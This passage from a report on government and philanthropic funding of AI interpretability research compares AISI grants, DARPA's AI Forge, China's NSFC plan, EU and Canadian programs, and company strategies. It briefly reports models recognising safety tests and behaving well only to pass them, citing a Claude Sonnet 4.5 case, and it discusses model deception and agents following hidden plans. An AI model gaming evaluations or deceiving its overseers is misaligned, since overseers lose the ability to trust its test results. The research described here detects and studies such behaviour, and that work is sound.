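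AISI has a direct interest in the answer because it tests advanced models for the British government, and its results are less reliable if the models can recognize its tests. The ELLIS grant resembles a defense contract in that the funder needs the research for its own work. A foundation might care just as much about the problem, but it has no testing program that depends on solving it.

The grant is also large for academic interpretability. It covers five people for two years, which allows up to £100,000 per person per year, including overhead, within the fund's usual limit of £1 million. At that rate, Yao's NSF grant for work on code models would pay for about one person. The British department's commitment also exceeded the 4 to 6 months that AISI had recommended for projects it funded directly, so the recommendation evidently wasn't strict.

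It is less certain how much of the work depended on the grant. Abdelnabi had already published research on test awareness, which AISI's agenda cites several times, and would probably have continued it. But it's much less likely that five people would have worked on it full time without the grant.

These four projects are too few to show how much of the £27 million went to interpretability, especially as AISI picked three of them for variety. If the money were spread evenly over eleven research areas, interpretability would get five or six projects and about £2.5 million. That is a crude guess, and the real figure could easily be double or half that.

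### The institute's smaller grants

AISI has run two other grant programs, neither designed for interpretability. The Systemic Safety Grants pay for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Granted AI, a grants directory, also lists an initial budget of £4 million, out of a planned £8.5 million. Its list of topics includes misinformation, jobs and infrastructure safety, but not interpretability.

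The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was a more plausible source of funding. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project in four areas, which My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. A lie detector would fit under control or alignment. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to take their ideas to the Alignment Project, so the two programs overlapped.

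In *Grants*, the AI Security Institute also asks Challenge Fund applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders make additionality a requirement so openly. The requirement is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant. AISI could learn more by checking what the rejected applicants went on to do.

### A bigger bet on mathematical guarantees

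Britain has put more money into a different approach to AI safety, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, has a £59 million program for this called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the program's teams as experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification, and fitting technology into society. Researchers could prove that a controller will never overload a power grid without knowing how the neural network inside it makes decisions. Interpretability might still help where no proof is possible, and ARIA also supports the Alignment Project. When that project launched, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said that rigorous work on understanding AI systems would complement Safeguarded AI.

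### No second round in 2026

When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. The British government said the same, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to check back. But AISI now says on the fund's website that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other grant programs for academics.

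AISI gives no reason there. The change most affects people who had spent months preparing a proposal and the 41 shortlisted teams that AISI had helped but did not fund. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals and apply again. The change also leaves current grantees without an obvious next source of British funding. A two-year project that began in early 2026 will end in early 2028, at about the same time as NSF's agreement to fund NDIF.

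## AI Forge, the US defense and science program of 2026

AI Forge pays American universities for one-year projects on making AI systems understandable, controllable and hard to attack. DARPA leads the program and NSF co-leads it. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Interpretability is one of AI Forge's main subjects, whereas in NSF's earlier safety program it was one possible tool among many. The agencies announced AI Forge in June 2026. Its rules and priorities are public, but it has no results yet.

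### From the AI Action Plan to a program

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which includes a short section on interpretability, control and robustness (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration argues that AI is hard to predict when people can't explain its outputs, which makes it hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

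The White House therefore wanted interpretability so that the military could use AI more. Someone worried about dangerous AI might want the same experiments to find out which systems nobody should use yet.

Under the plan, DARPA was to start a program with CAISI and NSF. The plan also called for the next national research plan to give these subjects priority, and for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. The section provided no funding for these measures.

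The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations and counted seven as completed and 54 as partly implemented by August 27, 2026. Most of the evidence was announcements, solicitations and similar paperwork. The audit doesn't discuss AI Forge by name, but the program fitted that pattern. In August 2026 it had a website, a set of challenges and an application process, but no active projects.

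### What the Federation of American Scientists had proposed

In its memo on interpretability, the Federation of American Scientists called for Congress to fund the research through agencies such as DARPA and NSF. It also called for agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups and, when buying AI for high-stakes work, to favor systems that people can understand.

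The purchasing rule would add the risk of an opaque system to its cost. Suppose one system costs $10 million and another, which is easier to inspect, costs $11 million. If the agency values the extra risk of the opaque system at $2 million, the $11 million system is the better buy. According to the memo, the rule would require a ranking of systems by interpretability, which is currently difficult to define.

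The author gives no dollar figure for research funding but lists many ways to provide it, including grants, prizes, tax credits for companies that do interpretability research, and a promise that the government will be the first customer for new tools.

Two forecasts make the proposal urgent. AI companies projected that it could take five to ten years to understand model internals reliably, while some experts expected human-level general AI as early as 2027. If both are right, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. Both forecasts are uncertain, and even if they are right, more money might not make models understandable in time.

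It is unclear whether the memo influenced the Action Plan. The memo probably came first, since it discusses the administration's AI policy without mentioning the plan. But it also cites similar requests from a national research plan in 2019 and a national security commission in 2021. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), which the Federation also published, called for research on understanding and evaluating unexpected AI behavior in June 2025. The White House could have taken the idea from any of these. AI Forge meets the request for research funding and brings companies into the work, but it doesn't change how agencies buy AI.

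### Who set the problems

DARPA and its partners held a workshop in January 2026 to decide what the program should study. Representatives of eight companies that build the most advanced AI models met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, along with other officials. According to DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge*, the participants agreed on the challenges. The report's writers also consulted the people who drafted the Action Plan.

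DARPA does not list university researchers among the participants, although universities will lead all of the projects. Academics might have pointed out which problems were ready for a one-year project and which first needed several years of basic work.

The report, published on June 1, 2026, sets out fifteen challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA planned to update them every six months because the field changes quickly.

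DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people, which includes both explainability and mechanistic work. The program's goal is what DARPA calls operational interpretability, which means methods that suit a particular user's job and that researchers have tested on realistic missions. This goal would also fit the analyst and the drone operator from the Explainable AI program, but AI Forge directly addresses the mechanisms inside a model as well.

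### Five interpretability challenges, and which need model internals

**Causal methods that predict behavior.** DARPA wants to turn recent academic work on the causes of model behavior into tests that operators can use. It complains that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. In the Dallas experiment, finding "Texas" in the activations was this weaker kind of evidence, and replacing it with "California" was the causal test.

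The challenge also includes working out how a mechanism will behave under stress and how a model's logic shifts while it operates. In the Dallas example, researchers might test whether the model still uses the state when the prompt is garbled or buried in a long document. This work requires access to the model's internals. DARPA also suggests using the same methods on models trained on scientific data, to extract ideas that scientists haven't had yet.

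DARPA asks how investigators can use black-box analysis, "without access to model internals", to find the cause of an AI agent's failure over a long series of actions. An agent is a system that takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, often with little supervision. For example, an agent managing deliveries of spare parts might misread a date at step 12 and, as a result, send the parts to the wrong base at step 300.

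They might restart the agent from a saved copy of step 11, correct the date, and see whether the parts arrive. Because a model's output can vary by chance, they would have to run the original and corrected versions many times. DARPA also wants tools that monitor agents continuously and keep trustworthy records, so that officials can work out who was responsible.

This work resembles an accident investigation more than mechanistic interpretability. The government still has good reason to fund it, because an agency that uses a closed model over the internet usually cannot see the model's activations.

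**Automated explanation.** Experts currently spend a lot of time on each explanation of a model, which won't be practical if the military uses many models for many tasks. DARPA wants systems that automatically produce explanations for different kinds of users and that work with images and audio as well as text. Researchers could study a model's internals, as they did when they used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons, or only its behavior.

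DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent but unfaithful explanations, leading people to trust a system too much, so it requires continuous checks of them. This requirement is a clear improvement on the Explainable AI program, whose managers called user studies the gold standard.

The challenge on agents concerns the whole system around a model, including how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. Some of this is easy to see, since an agent's memory may be a text file and its tool use may appear in a log. But a plan might exist only in the model's activations, or the model might write down one plan and follow another.

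DARPA suggests behavioral "fingerprints" that identify common kinds of failure, and methods that trace strange behavior to a particular part of training. It also wants to reconstruct an agent's internal state. Studying the model's internals would help with that, but a project on this challenge would not need to.

**Evaluation of scientific AI.** The last challenge is how people can judge an AI system's scientific work when the system knows more than they do. A computer can check some proofs and code, but a new hypothesis in biology may take years to confirm. DARPA proposes combining expert judgment with AI judges, and testing whether those judges are reliable.

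The work is about whether a result is right, regardless of how the model found it. It doesn't require examining the model's internals, so it is interpretability only in a loose sense.

Five of the fifteen challenges concern interpretability, but only the challenge on causal methods clearly requires access to model internals. Research on internals could therefore get much less than a third of the money, though it could gain a little from the AI control topic, where DARPA invites some work on internals.

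### A shorter list for the second round

The program has already revised its challenges. The front page of its website, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine for the second round. The company GovSignals runs the site.

Interpretability now has two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Both address whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, then establish what caused it and how to correct it. Evaluation of scientific AI has moved to a new fourth area, AI assurance, where it fits better.

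The new wording emphasizes failures over general understanding. A mechanistic interpretability lab could still propose to find the internal cause of a failure, or to use activations as an early warning. But a lab that wants to study how a model normally stores facts would have to explain which failure this would help predict. Interpretability's share of the challenges has also fallen from a third to two in nine, though that is weak evidence of its share of the money.

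### From abstract to demonstration

Before asking for proposals, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks, until June 22, to describe their staff, equipment and experience. Each university had to send a single response, approved by a senior official, and rank the three research areas by interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as evidence of urgent nationwide demand, but responding committed a university to very little, so the number is better evidence of curiosity than of demand.

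The rankings would be more informative. They would show how many universities put interpretability first, but DARPA has apparently not published them.

Universities apply through a forum that Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions and describes how a proposal moves through the forum:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for abstracts to the forum's members.
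2. Each university chooses one project and submits an abstract of up to five pages, with a letter of endorsement, résumés and other forms.
3. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the program's Governing Council, which decides which teams to invite to Pitch Day.
4. At Pitch Day, a lead investigator from each team presents the project, preferably in person. The university pays for the trip.
5. The Governing Council chooses the winners.
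6. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
7. The team works for 12 months, then demonstrates its results to the Governing Council.

DARPA leads AI Forge's Governing Council and NSF co-leads it, according to *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a presentation by the DARPA official who manages the program. The council provides management and basic funding, and approves the projects.

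Two other groups advise it. The frontier companies form a Scientific Advisory Board, which helps select projects, contributes to the challenges and supplies credits for using models. A National Security Advisory Board provides military and intelligence problems, and data similar to those from real operations. Marge's diagram doesn't show whether the companies score, rank or only comment on proposals.

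Either way, the companies have more influence than Open Philanthropy had in its program with NSF. DARPA also told universities that company representatives might read their responses to the request for information. A lab may be reluctant to share its plans if it sees one of these companies as a rival or wants to publish unflattering findings about that company's models.

### The terms

DARPA announced projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. For the first round, the program set a cap of $1.5 million, which includes salaries and overhead but not computing. An interpretability team could therefore rent a server like NDIF's for a year without using any of its staff budget.

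A full award would be large for one academic project, paying about eleven times as much per year as Yao's NSF grant for work on code models. It would be within the range that DARPA offered each Explainable AI team, but those teams had four years. A university that wins $1.5 million for 12 months has to find experienced people almost immediately, so the awards favor large labs that already employ postdoctoral researchers and engineers. Like the British grants, they are a poor way to support a new doctoral student.

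Each university can submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. If more than one arrives, the program evaluates only the first that meets its requirements. An interpretability group at a large university may therefore have to compete with colleagues in computer security for the university's one submission.

If all 129 institutions applied in the first round and their abstracts were spread evenly across the topics, interpretability would attract 43, with eight or nine on causal methods. The real numbers could be very different. The limit gives smaller universities a better chance, but it also prevents the Governing Council from choosing the two best interpretability projects if both come from Berkeley. A researcher can get around the limit by joining another university's team, since the program doesn't restrict how many abstracts someone may co-lead.

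The lead investigator and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA originally expected this rule to cover other key researchers too. In the version that GovSignals published, a researcher on a work visa can be a technical lead, but every foreign participant must complete security forms and get approval before Pitch Day. Permanent residents have to submit the forms too. This could slow AI labs in particular, because many of their students and postdoctoral researchers come from abroad.

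National laboratories and federally funded research centers can't take part. Companies and consultants can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves them.

The program encourages teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, including researchers in other countries and companies that contributed nothing. This is unusually open for a national security program. DARPA classes the work as fundamental research, so most of it should be far removed from secret systems.

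### Winners, budget and models

Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced the first winners. GovSignals reported that the first round had closed, and in August 2026 the site showed no active projects or published results. According to the front page, the next schedule was due on October 23, and in late November that date was still listed as upcoming. Even a team that began work in December 2026 would not have to demonstrate anything until December 2027.

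The total budget is also unknown. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. At the first round's cap, five awards would cost $7.5 million and ten $15 million, before computing and administration. If a third of that went to interpretability, that would be $2.5 million to $5 million a year. This estimate is a guess, but it suggests AI Forge probably costs less per year than the Explainable AI program did.

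NSF's contribution is not public either. NSF takes part through its growing technology directorate, so AI Forge may have taken little money from the computing directorate's interpretability grants. The site also lists the Army, Navy, Air Force and several other agencies as sponsors, without indicating whether they pay for anything.

The agencies haven't named the eight companies at the workshop or those supplying models. What the companies will supply matters even more for interpretability. DARPA promises access to "frontier-scale compute and models", which the first round provides through the cloud. Credits for a closed model's text interface would be enough for the black-box challenge but not for finding the internal mechanism behind a decision.

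A team working on causal methods would therefore probably have to run an open-weight model on rented computers. The program will pay for that, but NDIF's free service or an ordinary cloud grant might also cover it. AI Forge would add much more if a company let a university team run interventions on a closed model, even under supervision. The program could naturally arrange this through the companies that already sit on its board and provide liaisons, but DARPA has not publicly promised such access.

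### Does AI Forge complement commercial research?

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect these challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", and that AI Forge will complement commercial AI research rather than duplicate it. Marge is blunter: "The market will not solve this organically." Yet the companies helped to choose the challenges, which suggests that they want the answers.

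Research can be worth funding even when no single company would pay for it. Suppose a method for finding out why agents fail would cost $5 million to develop and be worth $1 million to each of eight companies. Together they would gain $8 million, but none would spend $5 million to gain $1 million. If the government pays, all eight benefit. DARPA calls such research "pre-competitive", and open-source licenses suit it because they stop any one company from keeping the result to itself.

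Companies are also well placed to identify the gap, because they know what they are not working on. Some of the military's needs have few commercial equivalents. An agent that handles information at several levels of secrecy must not leak it from one level to another, and a system that helps direct weapons must meet strict certification standards. A company could reasonably decide that such a small market doesn't justify a research team.

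But the same example weakens the case for public money. Eight companies could split the $5 million at $625,000 each. Each might hope that the others would pay, so an agreement isn't certain, but they have the money and met in January to agree on a list of problems. OpenAI has already contributed to a common fund, the British Alignment Project.

Companies are also probably working on some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists' memo credits the companies building the most advanced AI with several recent advances in interpretability. Companies also sell agents to businesses, and a bank whose agent makes a costly mistake at step 300 of a task will want to know why as much as the Pentagon would. Much of DARPA's text on agents and automated explanation would apply equally well to hospitals.

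The companies get a lot in return for their advice and model credits. Marge lists intellectual property, early software, a pool of talent and help with security clearances for their facilities among the benefits. DARPA also tells companies the program will help them build credibility in national security and draw on "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". A company that was planning to hire people for this research might reasonably wait to see what the universities produce, in which case government funding would be crowding out private spending.

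DARPA hopes instead to crowd in private funding, by reducing the risk of these research directions so that companies will invest in them later. When DARPA says "immediate", it is claiming that companies won't pay for the research soon enough, not that the research will never make money.

That claim is believable for tests of causal methods under military conditions, because these tests are expensive, specialized and unlikely to interest many other customers. The claim is much weaker for agents, since companies are already losing time and money to the same failures. Overall, AI Forge probably contributes more to interpretability through the setting in which it tests methods than through the methods themselves.

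The first list of winners will help test this, but it won't show what the companies would have done without the program. DARPA could get better evidence by asking the eight companies what they already spend on each challenge and publishing the totals without naming any company.

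## Public programs in China, the European Union, Canada and elsewhere

China has a national research plan for explainable AI, and the European Union has held a grant competition called Explainable and Robust AI. Both seem to fund much less interpretability research than their titles suggest, and Canada's AI safety program funds very little. The clearest example of public funding for mechanistic interpretability outside the United States and Britain comes from the European Research Council (ERC), which has no interpretability program but lets scientists propose their own subjects.

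### China's plan for explainable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) mainly funds basic research. One of its "major research programs" is on explainable and generalizable AI methods. Each year, NSFC publishes a guide to the topics it will fund and the number of awards it plans. The translation of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) notes that the Chinese word in the title can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", so the title doesn't show which kind of research the program funds.

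In its 2022 guide, NSFC criticized deep learning as a "black box" with weak theoretical foundations, and said that it needed too much data and computing and that carefully altered inputs could fool it. The agency set three goals: to work out the basic principles of deep learning, to build new methods that combine learning with explicit rules, and to use AI in science. It also wanted to support China's "dominant position" in international competition over science and technology.

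The first goal is mostly mathematical. For example, a researcher might prove how quickly a network's errors on new data shrink as it trains on more examples. Such a theorem covers a whole class of networks, but it wouldn't show whether Gemma identified Texas before it answered Austin in the Dallas experiment. The second goal is close to what DARPA called interpretable models. None of these goals is to explain a particular trained model, as that experiment did.

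The plan's 2023 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) had no separate topic on how large language models work. The 2024 guide added one, which included how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt and why writing out their reasoning helps them. But in the 2026 guide, most of the topics were applications in science, medicine and engineering.

The table shows the awards that NSFC planned each year. The totals multiply the number of awards by their size.

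| Year | Planned awards (yuan) | Total (millions of yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 of 800,000; 6–8 of 3 million | 34–44 |
| 2023 | 25–30 of 800,000; 6–8 of 3 million | 38–48 |
| 2024 | About 25 of up to 800,000; about 6 of 3 million | About 38 |
| 2025 | About 15 of 400,000; about 6 of 3 million; about 3 of 8–12 million | 48–60 |
| 2026 | About 5 of 2 million; about 4 of 3–5 million | 22–30 |

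The five years total 180 to 220 million yuan, or $25 million to $31 million at the translators' exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. That is less than half the cost of DARPA's Explainable AI program, but the Chinese total covers only direct costs, and salaries are lower in China. The planned total for 2026 is about half that for 2025.

Only a small part of this funding is for research on how models work. In 2025, two of the five topics for the smallest grants came close to that subject. One was the theory of training, including "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. The other was the fundamentals of large models, including how they reason in several steps. If NSFC spread the 15 small grants evenly, these two topics got six of them, worth 2.4 million yuan (about $330,000) over three years, or 4% to 5% of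 the year's planned funding. One of the largest projects also included some work on why training a model to predict the next word is so effective.

In other topics, "explainable" had a different meaning. NSFC wanted explainable methods for chemistry that would reveal how complex reactions proceed. A chemist could use such a method to learn about a reaction without necessarily learning anything about the neural network involved.

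The 2026 guide has eleven topics, including fusion reactors, aircraft engines and the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Only one is mainly about how neural networks work, but it is substantial. It includes finding out what makes a network tend to memorize rather than reason, and testing the answer on models with at least a billion parameters. The Dallas experiment addressed a similar question about a single fact.

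The same team must also explain how a model's performance depends on its size and training, compare at least three training algorithms, and design a new type of model that outperforms the standard one. The team would get 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $690,000) over three years for all of this work. Yao's grant from the US NSF is near the top of that range but requires only a study of how models write code.

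NSFC's guides list topics but not grant winners, so some winning teams may do more interpretability research than the topics suggest, as the US NSF's sparse autoencoder grantees probably did. But NSFC requires lead applicants to hold a senior professional title and excludes postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, a disadvantage in a field where junior researchers do much of the work.

China also has much larger AI budgets that mention explainability. In 2022, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) planned to spend 472 million yuan on 16 AI research tasks, more than twice the total of all five NSFC guides. This sum should not be counted as interpretability funding. In the ministry's draft of the call, one task with "explainable" in its title was about education, and it aimed mainly to explain schoolchildren rather than AI models. Researchers would use video, behavior and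 physiological signals to model how the children think and feel, then predict how well they were learning with at least 85% accuracy.

### Europe's competition for explainable and robust AI

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research program. For much of its funding, the European Commission sets a topic, and groups of universities, companies and institutes from several countries bid for the money. In late 2023, the Commission canceled a planned €30 million competition on explainable and robust AI, according to Ideal-ist, a network that helps applicants. In April 2024, the Commission opened another with the same title and half the budget.

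Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* reproduces the European Commission's text. The Commission wanted systems that could explain how they reached a conclusion in a way that is "meaningful to the user". This is explainability in the older sense, much like what DARPA had wanted for its analysts. The Commission also acknowledged that existing explainable AI methods normally can't give the reasons behind a generative model's output. That limitation was a good argument for studying model internals, but the Commission left the choice of method to applicants.

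Applicants could also choose to work on robustness, meaning reliable performance in real conditions, instead of explainability. All applicants needed experts on specific practical uses and had to address concerns such as racial and gender bias. Projects were supposed to produce technology that worked in a laboratory or a realistic setting. A mechanistic interpretability lab could have joined such a project but would have had trouble leading one.

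The Commission received 131 proposals. Its evaluators judged 92 of them good enough to fund, and those 92 requested €673 million, about 45 times the budget. The Commission chose three, with a cutoff at the perfect score of 15, and eleven proposals that scored 14 or more were not chosen. These figures don't separate the demand for explainability research from the demand for robustness research.

RobustifAI appears to be one of the winners. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its budget as around €9 million over three years. Its 18 partners, in ten EU countries and beyond, want to make generative AI more reliable in machines that work closely with people. They plan to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, so the project isn't mainly interpretability research. Split evenly, the budget would give each partner about €170,000 a year, enough for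 one or two researchers.

AIXPERT, another EU-funded project, is closer to explainability than to interpretability. HaDEA, the agency that manages it, lists it among six projects on trustworthy AI and describes a platform that can incorporate various AI models and is meant to be explainable, accountable and transparent (HaDEA, 2026). A platform built for many kinds of model probably can't depend much on the internals of any one of them.

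### European grants for work on model internals

The ERC, also part of Horizon Europe, lets scientists choose their own subjects and funds one lead researcher instead of a large group. In 2024, it awarded a Starting Grant, which is for early-career researchers, to Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Haifa. Israeli universities can compete because Israel takes part in Horizon Europe.

Belinkov's project, Control-LM, is plainly mechanistic interpretability research. According to CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, Belinkov will study how language models store and recall information, partly so that researchers can correct outdated facts. The project also covers how models reason and how training produces their internal mechanisms, and Belinkov plans to build a standard benchmark for the field.

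The benchmark may be the most useful part for other labs. When each lab tests its own method on its own examples, the results are hard to compare, as they were in DARPA's Explainable AI program.

Technion (2024) reported that 494 Starting Grants totaled €780 million that year, an average of €1.58 million, though Belinkov's may differ, and that 11% of applicants succeeded. An interpretability researcher had far better odds of winning a Starting Grant than of winning the competition on explainable and robust AI, where about 2% of proposals succeeded.

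Open Philanthropy supported Belinkov before the ERC did. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) describes a grant that he shared with David Bau, the director of NDIF, for methods to trace and analyze world knowledge in language models. The ERC project covers much the same subject. Philanthropic money may have helped Belinkov develop the idea enough to win public funding, although he might have won the ERC grant anyway.

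Two newer Starting Grants are harder to classify, because either project could improve understanding of models in general without examining the activations of any particular one. Michael Hahn, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, received €1.5 million over five years to strengthen the theoretical foundations of AI reasoning, according to Saarland University's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026). That is €300,000 a year, more than twice what Yao gets from the US NSF's program for early-career professors. Haggai Maron, also at the Technion, studies how AI models learn, adapt and make decisions, according to the American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future*.

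The EU also supports interpretability through the Marie Skłodowska-CurieActions, which pay for researchers' training and moves between countries. CORDIS's *Computational neuroscience to advance Explainable AI* describes one such project, Neurosci-ANN, which applies methods from brain research to artificial neural networks. The project studies how groups of neurons in a network's hidden layers contribute to its decisions, whereas network dissection labeled neurons one at a time.

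Europe's experience resembles that of the US NSF, whose safety program mostly funded work on robots and vehicles, while an ordinary grant paid for Yao's mechanistic work. Officials who write a funding topic usually start from a problem that users have, such as a system they can't trust, and researchers in many fields can claim to solve it. In an open competition, a researcher studying model internals doesn't have to present the work as something else. But nobody has set money aside for the subject, so it could get several grants one year and none the next.

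### Canada's safety program

In November 2024, the Canadian government agreed to give the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) C$27 million (about US$20 million) for AI safety research. The agreement runs until March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that funds it. CIFAR uses the money to run the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which is separate from the US office with the same acronym that works on AI Forge.

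Interpretability is not one of the program's main concerns. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the program would start with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists risks including discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Research on model internals might help with several of these, but so might many other kinds of research.

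CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Two research networks received C$700,000 each, one to work on AI systems' bias against dialects and the other on AI-generated evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. The other ten projects received C$100,000 each for one year.

Yoshua Bengio's project is the only one of the twelve that is mainly about explaining language models. According to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), Bengio wants to train AI to find the hidden reasons behind a piece of text and judge how accurate those explanations are. The trained system could then monitor AI agents. The plan has a lot in common with Scientist AI, the LawZero system that the Alignment Project supports. Bengio's project seems to be about generating and checking explanations, and may not involve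 looking at activations at all. His C$100,000 grant is about 4% of what CIFAR awarded that year.

The awards of early 2026 added little interpretability research. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight projects from the social sciences and humanities, on subjects such as Indigenous governance of AI, political persuasion and chatbots that imitate empathy. Canada, like Australia, also backs the British-led Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the four Canadian projects there draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Of the 24 projects in total, one is about explaining language models, and perhaps none relies mainly on examining a model's internals.

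However, CIFAR had announced awards of only about C$4 million, or 15% of the total, by March 2026, about a third of the way through the agreement. It then invited proposals for up to three more networks (Memorial University, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, 2026). If one of them studied interpretability and received C$700,000, as the first two networks did, it would get seven times as much as Bengio's project.

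## How government priorities differ from those of philanthropists and companies

In 2025 and 2026, philanthropists, companies and governments all moved toward interpretability research aimed at specific tasks, such as detecting when a model is lying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US program AI Forge, two philanthropic funders and Google DeepMind's interpretability team all asked for this kind of work. The three groups still differ in who can apply, which risks concern them most, and who can examine the internals of closed models.

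### Two philanthropic programs

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, and more if the applications were good enough. Seven of its 21 research areas, or a third, were under "model transparency". Interpretability made up the same share of AI Forge's first challenges.

Five of the seven concern the internals of models: using those internals for practical purposes, monitoring a model through its activations, finding the features it represents, studying small "toy" models that isolate one puzzle, and building benchmarks to compare methods. The other two concern getting models to do more of their reasoning in words, so that people can read it.

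Open Philanthropy starred its favorite research areas, and the only one it starred in this group was practical uses of interpretability. It explained that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that treat the model as a black box. It also wanted people to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most popular way of finding features.

Another starred area, outside the transparency group, is using activations to estimate how often a model will do something very rare but terrible. If a model misbehaves on one in a billion prompts, testers choosing prompts at random would need to try about a billion to expect one failure. A method based on activations might produce an estimate from far fewer.

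In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a narrower pilot program on deception by language models. It defined deceptive behavior as saying or doing something that contradicts what the model internally represents as true or best. Researchers could propose methods for detecting such behavior, methods for steering models away from it, or applications of either. Schmidt Sciences would not fund work on a better sparse autoencoder unless the researchers also tested whether it helped detect or reduce deception.

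The program's hardest condition is that a new tool should outperform methods that have no access to the model's parameters. Reading a model's activations adds nothing if asking it "Are you lying?" works just as well. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which "blue teams" must find deceptive behaviors they don't know about in advance. This tests whether an interpretation is true much better than the user studies in DARPA's Explainable AI program did, because a convincing but false account won't help a blue team.

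### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind want

Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Amodei, compares this to a brain scan. Before releasing a model, the company would check it for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users trick it into giving dangerous help.

Amodei also has commercial reasons to invest in interpretability. Some customers can't use an AI system whose decisions can't be explained. Mortgage lenders, for example, must explain their decisions by law. Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in such industries, and Amodei tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

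Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, according to Nanda's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. *Neel Nanda*, a profile of the team's leader by MATS, a training program for safety researchers, lists detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems among the team's aims.

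The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved their scores on technical measures, such as how closely they reproduce a model's activations. But Nanda admits that nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a probe built from a sparse autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

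Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic of what to do instead. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behavior had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, this simple edit worked better than more complex methods.

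A commenter on Nanda's post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. If that's right, ordinary public grants become more valuable as foundations and companies become more practical. Yao won a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Belinkov won one from the European Research Council, in competitions that didn't require applicants to name a danger. A researcher who wants to know how a model does arithmetic would have a better chance in such competitions than with Schmidt Sciences or AISI.

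### Aims and terms side by side

The first table compares what the sources want from the research, and whether they give researchers access to closed models.

| Source | Main users of the results | Main danger | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, 2017 | Military analysts and operators | Misplaced trust in a system | None needed, since teams built their own systems |
| NSF safety program, 2023 | Engineers of cars, robots and other systems | Unsafe behavior without an attacker | None offered |
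| Alignment Project, 2025 | AISI's testers, AI developers | Deception and loss of control | Credits for text interfaces |
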